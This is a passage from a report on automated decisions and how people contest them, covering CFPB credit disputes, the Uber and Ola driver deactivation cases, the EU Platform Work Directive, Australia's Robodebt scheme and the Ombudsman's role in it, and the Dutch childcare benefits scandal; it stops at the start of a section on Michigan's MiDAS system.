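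In 2026 the CFPB tightened access to its complaint system. People must now dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining, and those who create online accounts must verify an email address and a phone number, according to Kiplinger's *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints*. Requiring people to go to the bureau first is reasonable in principle, since UK consumer schemes also send people to the company first. But the bureaus' records may not show reliably whether someone has done so. About 90% of complainants in the CFPB's 2025 analysis said they had already tried to resolve the problem, while Equifax confirmed this for around 37% and TransUnion for around 30%.

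The industry's trade association had asked in January for restrictions on complaints, including a limit on the number from one phone number and a ban on using one internet address for several people's complaints. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Moves to Protect Credit Reporting Companies* objects that the ban could shut out people who complain from libraries or domestic violence shelters. The CFPB has also stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, which journalists had used to find patterns of harm.

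### Who enforces the law

The January 2025 order required Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty, about $1.60 for each dispute it handled in a year. The changes to its procedures probably matter more. Equifax agreed to improve its online dispute form, avoid relying on faulty information from creditors and stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that.

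The CFPB sued Experian over its dispute handling in the same month, and the case was still active in March 2026. The agency had approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it, and settlement talks ended after Donald Trump became president in January 2025. In November 2025 the CFPB also ended an earlier order against TransUnion about credit freezes, which let people block access to their reports. The agency said TransUnion had met its obligations, but the decision removed years of planned monitoring, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*.

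The CFPB has since lost nearly 40% of its staff, FedScoop reports. The FTC can still sue, but it cannot conduct the routine inspections that might find a faulty process before millions of people complain. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) calls on states to take over. It is unclear how much they can do, because the CFPB now says that federal law overrides state bans on putting medical debts in credit reports. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, mentions possible legal challenges to that position.

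Consumers can also sue. A credit bureau that wilfully breaks the law may owe the consumer between $100 and $1,000 even if the consumer cannot prove a financial loss, and a losing company normally pays the consumer's legal fees. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, however, consumers have generally had to show concrete harm, such as a lender having seen the false entry.

CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact both the credit bureau and the company that supplied the information. Someone who writes only to that company generally cannot sue it for a poor investigation, because the right to sue arises once a credit bureau forwards the dispute to it.

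Sheppard sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion settled shortly after ProPublica published her story, while Equifax and Experian denied her allegations and continued to fight the case, according to a later ProPublica article.

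## Dismissal by app: the Uber and Ola drivers' cases

Unlike Rebecca Sheppard, the Colorado accountant who knew which entry on her credit report was wrong, the British drivers whom Uber accused of fraud did not know what they were supposed to have done. They sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, largely to find out. Drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, brought a similar case there.

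### The accusations and the first rulings

WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary, describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber sent each driver a notice, but nobody at the company spoke to them or heard their side. The drivers lost a significant part of their income.

The drivers asked for their personal data and for an explanation of how Uber's systems had led to the decision. The Dutch courts read the right to an explanation as limited to solely automated decisions, so Uber had a strong reason to show that its staff had been involved.

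According to the law firm De Clercq's summary of Uber's account, software detected possible fraud and a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber said it deactivated an account only if two team members agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim that the decisions were unlawful.

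Ola was less successful in court that month. The court ordered it to explain the logic of the software that deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips classified as invalid. The legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) say this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

In another judgment, which became public in April 2021, the same court ordered Uber to restore five other British drivers' accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers said that Uber had accused them of fraud based on mistaken information from its technology, as Butler (2021) reported in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*. Uber had not appeared in the case, so the court gave judgment by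 default, without hearing about any human checks. The order is therefore weak evidence of what drivers could win against a company that defends itself.

### How the appeal court tested the human review

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola. It overturned the finding that Uber's staff had played a meaningful part in the deactivations. The court said the staff's reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

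Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case after the software flagged possible fraud. The court looked for signs that these investigations could have changed the result. WageIndicator's account of the appeal suggests that Uber could not point to cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then based its decision on that conversation. Uber also did not provide figures for how often this happened.

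The district court had relied on a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what staff had done. The rule that two employees had to agree did not show what they had done. If both see only the software's fraud signal and neither hears from the driver, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

The gaps in Uber's evidence suggest what might have satisfied the court, although the judgment did not list requirements. Uber could have produced records of what the reviewers examined, the drivers' replies to the accusations, and examples of staff clearing drivers the software had flagged. If, to use invented numbers, the team had investigated 1,000 signals and cleared 150 drivers after hearing from them, that would be good evidence that the reviewers had real authority and used it. If they had confirmed all 1,000, the software might have been extraordinarily accurate,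 but Uber would have needed to show how staff had established this. A company that conducts real reviews should have such records, but a driver cannot obtain them before going to court.

The court also required the companies to explain which factors they took into account and the relative weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision (Metikoš 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). The companies argued that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect their secrets by giving partial information, so refusing completely was neither proportionate nor necessary.

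The appeals covered dismissals and drivers' requests to know how the apps matched them with passengers, calculated fares and estimated the probability of fraud. The court granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's.

Metikoš calls the result a partial victory, because the duty to explain still applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that was not solely automated. The Uber case supports that preference, because the drivers needed two rounds of litigation over the Kraków staff's involvement before they could establish their right to know what the software had done.

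### An explanation, a penalty and no job

The appeal judgments gave the drivers a right to information but did not restore their accounts or award lost earnings. Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the district court found that it had not properly explained its decisions on two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent more information about its human reviews, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the automated part of the decisions.

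Uber owed the two drivers €4,000 for every day of non-compliance, and the total had reached €584,000 after 146 days. The judge refused to cap the payments and thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business model.

Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court found Uber had given a third driver enough information. Uber had explained that an automated rule used the number of cancelled rides for which the driver received a fee, the number of completed rides, and the ratio of cancelled to completed rides. The driver had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees in a short period, so the rule flagged possible fraud.

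The driver could check this explanation against their own trip records. If passengers had repeatedly failed to turn up at one busy station, for example, the driver could say so. Uber explained the rule in a few sentences, which makes it harder to believe that any useful explanation would ruin its fraud controls.

The daily penalties depended on how long Uber failed to comply, not on how much income a driver had lost. The third driver, who had received an adequate explanation, therefore had no claim to them. More than two and a half years after the first ruling, a court would still have to decide whether any of the accusations were true, unless Uber reconsidered them voluntarily.

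ADCU and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange backed the litigation. Few drivers who had just lost their income could have paid for years of proceedings in another country. Group support also made economic sense, because the cases raised the same questions about Uber's fraud system and each driver could recover little.

The data that drivers obtain can support a much larger claim. In 2026 the foundation WIE International sued Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries over the automated setting of pay and allocation of rides. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, relies on trip data from access requests. The consultancy Oxera estimated from this data that 48% of drivers in the Dutch sample had earned less per hour since Uber introduced these systems, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British sample, 66.7% had earned less, with an average loss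 of £5,337. The claimant commissioned these provisional estimates, and drivers who ask for their data may not be typical. Uber has not had to compensate anyone on the basis of the estimates.

### When a regulator brings the case

In Italy, a regulator took up the case of delivery riders, so they did not have to sue individually. In 2021 the data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, part of the Glovo delivery group, €2.6 million over the way it managed about 19,000 riders. Foodinho's software used ratings and other data to decide who got access to work. The Garante ordered the company to correct this and to give riders a way to get a person to intervene and to contest automated decisions.

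The Garante fined Foodinho again in November 2024, this time €5 million, for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. The company still lacked adequate safeguards for automated decisions, and the Garante ordered it to rewrite the messages it sent when it blocked or deactivated an account. The Garante had opened this investigation on its own initiative, after a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery.

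Each of the two fines comes to roughly €140 per rider, and the riders receive none of the money. An order can help thousands of people who never complained, but the second case suggests that the first order did not secure lasting compliance.

The Dutch authority took longer with Uber but imposed a much larger fine. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator passed the investigation to its Dutch counterpart, which fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, without any human involvement.

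Uber is appealing the fine. It told Reuters that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone the fraud system suspended, so it understates how many people lost work. Still, the authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover rather than drivers' losses. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

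Uber says it stopped the suspensions at issue in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The complaint and the Amsterdam cases may have influenced those changes, but the fine could not have, because it came four years after the second change.

Complaints like these depend on workers knowing their rights. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. The court cases and fines don't show how many people request human review or how often it reverses a decision.

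### The Platform Work Directive

Under EU Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, drivers could avoid much of the argument over whether a decision was solely automated. The directive covers work that companies organise through apps and websites, including driving, delivery, cleaning, care and translation. The rules below apply to employees and self-employed people, except some self-employed people who count as business users under another EU regulation.

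| Event | What the platform must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account, or a similarly harmful decision | Have a human take the decision | Before it takes effect |
| Any of these decisions, if an automated system took or supported it | Give written reasons | The day the decision takes effect |
| A worker's request for review | Send a precise, reasoned reply in writing | Two weeks |
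| A finding that the decision infringed the worker's rights | Correct it, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible | Two weeks for the correction |

Platforms must also give written reasons when they refuse to pay for work or change someone's contractual status with the help of an automated system. Workers can discuss a decision with a contact person who has the training and authority to deal with it. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, let those people override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. If a decision infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or stopping its use.

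In the earlier example, a courier's selfie failed to match the photo on file. Under the directive, software could detect the failed match but could not suspend the account by itself. If an employee suspended it, the courier would receive written reasons that day and could demand a review even though a human had made the decision. The right to review also covers decisions that software only supported, which solves the problem Metikoš identified in the Dutch judgments.

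The reviewer would still work for the platform. The duty to correct a decision applies only if the decision infringed the courier's rights, so a harsh decision that broke no rule might stand. A dissatisfied courier would have to go to a court or a regulator, much as the Uber drivers did, but would have written reasons for the decision.

Most workers cannot yet rely on these rules. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

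If governments are late in adopting the directive, the European Commission can take them to the CJEU, which can fine them. That does little for a driver suspended in Berlin in the meantime, because people generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has made it national law. The driver can still use the GDPR, but may have to prove that no human had a real part in the decision. The directive would not help the London drivers who won in Amsterdam, because the UK has left the EU.

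A late law may also be weak. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech Republic will use the directive to reduce protections in other areas of labour law, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

### Fraud and the cost of staff

Platforms have a reasonable case for acting quickly against fraud. Uber's systems looked for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. If a suspension has to wait for an employee to review the file, a dishonest driver can keep overcharging passengers in the meantime. Disclosing the exact threshold at which the software flags a driver could also let cheats stay just below it. Uber argued in the Amsterdam cases that fuller explanations would endanger its security and trade secrets.

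The argument for secrecy is strongest when applied to precise thresholds. It is much weaker as a reason not to tell a driver which trips looked suspicious, since an honest driver needs that information to answer the accusation and a dishonest one already knows about the trips. The appeal court's standard, which requires disclosure of the factors and their approximate importance, seems a sensible compromise.

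The argument about speed is harder to dismiss, because the directive requires a human decision even for a temporary suspension, so platforms would need staff on duty at night and at weekends. If a platform considered suspending 1,000 drivers a month and spent 30 minutes on each case, the reviews would take 500 hours, or the work of about three full-time employees, which a large platform could easily afford. Translators, interviews with drivers and round-the-clock cover would raise the cost, and a small platform would have fewer drivers to spread it across. Two-minute reviews would need fewer staff, but they might be no more than the symbolic act that the Amsterdam court rejected.

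*EU Platform Work Directive*, by the employers' law firm Littler, warns that the directive's stricter rules on automated systems may be challenging in some countries, and that businesses do not yet know how each government will define a platform. The firm is more worried about the directive's presumption that many platform workers are employees, which could cost companies far more than a team of human reviewers.

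### Job applicants

The directive gives the right to human review only to people who already work through a platform, so someone whom screening software rejects for an ordinary job has no such right. Applicants to a delivery platform get only some of the directive's protections, such as information about automated systems and limits on the use of personal data.

In the EU, a rejected applicant can turn to Article 22 of the GDPR, whose preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. But employers can often point to a human somewhere in the process. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications before choosing someone. The other 480 applicants could argue that the software alone rejected them, since nobody read their applications, but the employer might reply that the recruiter was free to read further down the list.

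Applicants would also find it harder than drivers to collect evidence. The Uber drivers knew that they had lost their accounts, had months of trips to compare with the accusation, and could turn to a union. A rejected applicant may receive only a polite email, or nothing, and has no contact with the other 479 applicants. New York City's hiring law would not help them get their applications reviewed again either.

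A successful challenge may also come too late to get a job applicant the job. Uber can reopen a driver's account without closing anyone else's, but an employer that has filled its only vacancy cannot hire the applicant without dismissing the person it chose. The review would have to happen before the employer makes an offer, or the applicant would need another remedy, such as compensation or a guaranteed interview for the next vacancy.

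## Robodebt and the Commonwealth Ombudsman

Australia already had an ombudsman with suitable powers when its government began raising welfare debts by computer, whereas Britain would have to create an AI ombudsperson. The Commonwealth Ombudsman takes complaints about federal departments free of charge, can investigate on its own initiative and can compel officials to answer questions. It investigated the debt scheme, known as Robodebt, in early 2017. The government kept using the scheme's central method, with one pause, until November 2019. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that the method had never been lawful.

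Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily.

### How averaging produced false debts

Centrelink, then part of the Department of Human Services, paid benefits that depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Tax records usually show only what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year.

*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved in Robodebt, describes how the scheme's software spread the income in the tax records evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the recipient had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. It demanded repayment from anyone who did not.

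Suppose, with an invented and simplified income test, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The employer's tax records show earnings of A$26,000 and wrongly list the job as lasting all year. Then

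average income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight,

supposed entitlement = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight, and

supposed overpayment = (500 − 50) × 13 = A$5,850.

A 10% recovery fee could raise the demand to A$6,435, although the worker owes nothing.

Correct employment dates would have protected this worker, because the software spread income only over the period the employer had reported, but they would not have helped a casual worker with irregular shifts. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, describes one such worker in the office's report on the scheme (Glenn 2017, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*). Mr S, a security guard, said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. His debt of A$3,777.43 fell to zero after he supplied more detail. Averaging could also understate a debt if someone earned most of their income in the fortnights when they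 claimed.

In 2014, before the scheme began, Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### Removing the staff checks

Human Services had compared benefit and tax records for years. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed most likely to be overpayments. A compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips. If these did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Internal guidelines allowed income averaging only after every other way of finding the actual income had failed.

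In July 2015 the department stopped asking employers. At first staff calculated the debts by hand, but from July 2016 software sent the letters, calculated the debts and issued the demands. The department expected 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, about 39 times the previous number. Staff still looked at some cases, such as those where the software could not accept a recipient's evidence, but if a recipient did not respond, a debt could arise without anyone examining the file.

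Robodebt shifted the work of finding evidence to people who had no power to demand it. The debts went back to 2010–11, but the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Some employers had closed. Some letters went to old addresses, and until 20 January 2017 the first letter gave no telephone number. The letter asked recipients to "confirm" their income, so people like Mr S accepted a correct annual total without realising that the software would average it.

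In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. The department could have treated this as a warning that letters were not reaching people, but under the scheme's rules, failing to respond led to a debt.

Ms H, another person in Glenn's report, received a demand for A$5,874.53. Tax records showed her working for one business for the whole of 2010–11, but she said she had left in November 2010 and had told Centrelink so at the time. The business had since changed hands several times, and she could not get payslips from it. When she asked Centrelink to contact the employer, it told her this was her responsibility. Her debt eventually fell to zero.

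### Asking the department to look again

Recipients could ask for a reassessment as often as they had new information, and then for an internal review. Those who persisted often had their debts reduced. Glenn gives before-and-after figures for six people, whose combined debts fell from A$20,597 to A$1,717. The Ombudsman's office chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often decisions were reversed overall.

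The pilot gives a rough measure of how many recipients sought review. They lodged 45 appeals, which the department counted as an appeal rate of 2%. By the time of the pilot report, the department's review officers had finished eight appeals and changed the result in seven, mostly because of slight miscalculations. The department listed the low appeal rate among the pilot's results, but it was poor evidence that the debts were right because so many people had not responded at all.

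Reassessment could also be slow and confusing. Ms D challenged a debt of A$2,203.24 online and said she got a text message confirming it at 2 a.m. the next day. She then took her payslips to a Centrelink office and asked again, and a specialist reduced the debt to A$332.21. Another recipient, Ms C, agreed to pay A$80 a week towards a debt of A$4,386.09 before the department reduced it to A$507.55. By then she had written to the minister that she had lost a job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. The Royal Commission later heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide.

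Human Services did not record successful reassessments as complaints. Glenn thought this might explain why complaints amounted to less than 1% of the letters sent. The department could therefore correct many individual debts with little sign in its complaint figures that the method was at fault.

### Tribunal rulings that nobody published

A recipient who lost an internal review could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could make the decision again. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, set aside a Robodebt debt. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and told Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain.

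This ruling identified the fault in the whole scheme, and the department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal. But the department followed the ruling only in that recipient's case. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on social security, so other recipients could not cite this one. Human Services did not tell other tribunal members about such rulings or its decisions not to appeal them. Some members accepted averaging, and the department used the disagreement among members to justify continuing.

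In 2018 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law, dropped an appeal against another adverse ruling. It had been warned in an internal memo that the appeal would make the legal problem public and undermine the "whole approach".

The tribunal worked well for individuals, who got an independent decision on both the facts and the law. It failed to correct the wider system because almost no one except the losing party knew how often that party had lost. The Ombudsman's office also seems not to have known about the rulings, though it sent out its draft report on Robodebt only two days after Carney's decision.

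### What the Ombudsman asked and the departments withheld

The Ombudsman received 331 complaints about Robodebt from November 2016 to March 2017, according to an answer on the Parliament of Australia website. The scheme had sent debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, so very few of them complained to the office. Complaints still prompted the office to open an own-initiative investigation in January 2017.

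The Ombudsman asked, among other things, whether the scheme followed the law. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services had advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials who knew of this advice met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention it. Two days later, one of these officials asked a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice for new advice. This time the lawyer wrote that the department could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure from the official had influenced it.

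On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. The department's staff drafted a reply with both pieces of advice attached, but Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to withhold the earlier one. The Ombudsman's staff had meanwhile obtained a 2015 briefing from Human Services to the minister, which referred to a need to change the law, and asked about it.

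Social Services then sent both pieces of advice on 1 March, falsely claiming that the 2014 advice no longer applied because Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to Social Services' concerns. It did not send the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the advice concerned the same method. Human Services also did not hand over draft legal advice that fell within the Ombudsman's request.

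The deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. More than a month before publishing its report, the office had legal advice against averaging and a briefing that said the law would have to change. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had still doubted the departments' legal position and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. The office also did not seek its own legal advice or use its powers to compel answers about the gaps and inconsistencies in what the departments had sent. Human Services officials treated the report's content as negotiable, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone at the Ombudsman's office had corrected them.

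### A report that found unfairness and left out the law

The Ombudsman published the report on 10 April 2017. It criticised the letters, the lack of help for vulnerable people and the poor planning. The Ombudsman considered it neither reasonable nor fair to make people collect evidence that was several years old or that they could not get. The report's eight recommendations included explaining averaging to recipients, using the department's powers to obtain records in hard cases, and evaluating the scheme before expanding it.

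The investigation led to some quick improvements. At a meeting on 6 January 2017, the Ombudsman's staff recommended including a phone number in the first letter, and the department added one two weeks later. The department also began to send letters by registered post, accept bank statements and pause debt recovery during internal reviews. These changes probably spared many people a false debt.

The report was much too lenient about accuracy. It said the debts were accurate, based on the information the department had when it made the decision. By that standard, our shop worker's A$5,850 debt is accurate too, because the software calculated it correctly from the wrong income.

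About 20% of the people who received a first letter turned out to have no debt, and critics called this the error rate. The report also accepted the department's defence of this figure, and Glenn replied to critics that some people would normally be able to explain a discrepancy and that the share had been similar under the old manual process. But the figure left out everyone whose debt was too high, such as Ms D, and everyone who owed nothing but never replied. Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high, and it said it had not. The report suggested testing a sizeable sample of debts, which would have been the right way to find out.

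The report explained that the law assessed income fortnight by fortnight, and it quoted the department's own guideline, which warned that averaging could give wrong results and that a debt needed supporting evidence. But it did not address whether an average was legally sufficient evidence of a debt. The office left the draft's passage on legality out of the final version.

Other parts of the report sounded like approval. In one paragraph, the Ombudsman wrote that the system's rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". That paragraph covered how the system handled different kinds of income, such as leave payments and allowances, and came before the discussion of averaging. Yet in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission cited that page for its statement that the Ombudsman found the system consistent with legislative requirements. That the report can be read this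 way helps explain why ministers found it useful in 2017.

An appendix to the Ombudsman's report contained a letter in which the head of Social Services said the scheme was operating in line with the law. Both departments later cited the report and the letter to defend the scheme. Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, used the report's wording to deflect criticism, and officials told his successor that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission concluded that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good" and gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy".

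Human Services suspended averaging for many recipients in February 2017 and resumed it in August. An employee now had to take a step before the software could calculate an averaged debt. This added a form of human oversight, but the employee applied the same unlawful method. Between 2017–18 and 2019–20, the department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated. Under the revised scheme, the share of people who received a first letter but had no debt rose to about 48%. Glenn had written that a figure well above the old 20% would be a concern.

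The Ombudsman had another chance to address whether averaging was lawful in 2019, when it drafted a new report on progress on the recommendations. The draft discussed the question. Renée Leon, then head of Human Services, told the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that comments on it might influence a pending court case. Manthorpe removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers gave Leon draft advice that the woman who had brought the case had good prospects of winning, but Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe. The office published the report in April and announced "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

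### The court cases that ended averaging

Madeleine Masterton, the woman in that court case, had asked the Federal Court in February 2019 to review her debt, and Human Services recalculated it within days. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a judgment on averaging, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. Deanna Amato brought a similar case in June, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling.

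By this time several lawyers had cast doubt on the scheme's legality, with little effect.

| Date | Who questioned averaging | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | Human Services removed references to averaging from its proposal |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, at the tribunal | Did not appeal, and changed only the individual debt |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, at a public conference | Human Services did not seek outside legal advice |
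| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm hired by Social Services | Paid for the draft advice but never had it finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers, in draft advice on the Masterton case | Took about five months to ask the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The litigation forced the government to get legal advice that it could not ignore. In October 2019 its barristers advised that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. Later that month, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid, with the government's consent.

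A class action began on the day of the announcement. The parties settled in November 2020, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. Most of its value was refunds and cancelled debts. Compensation came to A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 for each of the almost 400,000 people who had paid. Lawyers for the group later reopened the case using evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

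### Would stronger powers have helped?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July 2023 with 57 recommendations. It recommended a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman's investigations and better access for the Ombudsman to departments' records. It also recommended that a department's lawyers oversee its responses to the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman log communications with the department under investigation. It asked Parliament to preserve the Ombudsman's power to refer questions to whatever tribunal replaced the old one.

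Parliament enacted the first two of these in the Oversight Legislation Amendment Act, in force since 15 February 2025. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* explains that under the Act, officials must use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. This may include sending all relevant information, even if the Ombudsman did not specifically ask for it. An official who fails to help may face disciplinary action. The Act also makes it an offence to fail to provide reasonable facilities for access to records, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Federal government strengthens accountability measures after Robodebt inquiry*.

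If such a duty had existed in 2017, Wilson would have found it harder to justify withholding the 2014 advice, and the office might have received the instructions that exposed the false explanation. But the new law does not oblige an Ombudsman to act on what the office learns. Glenn had enough material to ask a tribunal or an independent lawyer about averaging, but did not. The Royal Commission criticised successive Ombudsmen for hesitating to use the powers they already had, and wrote that the office must be able to take a stand. Parliament cannot easily legislate for that, but it could require an Ombudsman who seriously doubts a scheme's legality either to refer the question or to publish the reasons for not doing so.

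Penalties for misleading the office have been light. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions from its investigation were not admissible in criminal proceedings. Separately, the public service commissioner found 12 breaches of duty by Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services until 2017, and 13 by Leon, according to The New Daily (2024). Both had already left the public service.

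The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. A ruling like Carney's should now reach other recipients, their lawyers and the Ombudsman. Publication may prove more useful than the new duty on officials, because it does not depend on a department being honest or an Ombudsman being courageous.

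The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The framework would give people a clear path to review, explain in plain language how the process works, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. Brookes reports in *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat* that the government accepted this and almost all the other recommendations in 2023. The 2025 Act does not contain the framework. A separate privacy law requires organisations to disclose certain uses of automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, but does not give anyone a right to human review.

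The 2025 Act also does not create the body that the Royal Commission suggested for monitoring and auditing automated decisions. The recommendation says this body would examine technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but it does not mention legality, although Robodebt's main fault was that it was unlawful. An auditor who checked only whether the software followed its specification might well have passed Robodebt, much as the Ombudsman's report did. The body would need to ask what evidence the law required for each decision and compare a random sample of results with properly investigated cases. Human Services' 2014 comparison shows that such a test was feasible before the scheme began.

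### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch National Ombudsman was much blunter in a similar situation. In August 2017, four months after Glenn's report, the office published an investigation into the tax authority's treatment of 232 families who received childcare benefits. The authority had suspected fraud at a childminding agency and stopped the parents' payments before establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. The Ombudsman called the approach disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The government did not begin paying compensation until late 2019, after journalists and members of parliament had pressed for answers for years.

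The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, far more than those 232 families. The tax authority demanded full repayment from them, often over small errors, and the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. Software also helped choose whom to investigate by giving each benefit application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and sending the riskiest to an employee for manual review. According to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, the employee was not told why an application had received a high score. The employee could ask the parent for more documents but could not judge whether the suspicion had any basis.

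The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021. The Dutch Ombudsman had criticised the tax authority early and clearly but could only recommend a remedy, and its investigation of 232 families did not stop the authority from treating thousands of others the same way. In Australia, the department accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations, but the unlawful debts continued because none called for an end to income averaging.

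## Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency averaged people's earnings, as Robodebt did, but it then used software to accuse many of them of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could flag a claimant, issue a fraud finding, add a penalty and start collecting the money without any employee taking part. The state later re-examined nearly 63,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, which gives evidence about unchallenged decisions, something few other schemes offer.

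### From a wage record to a penalty
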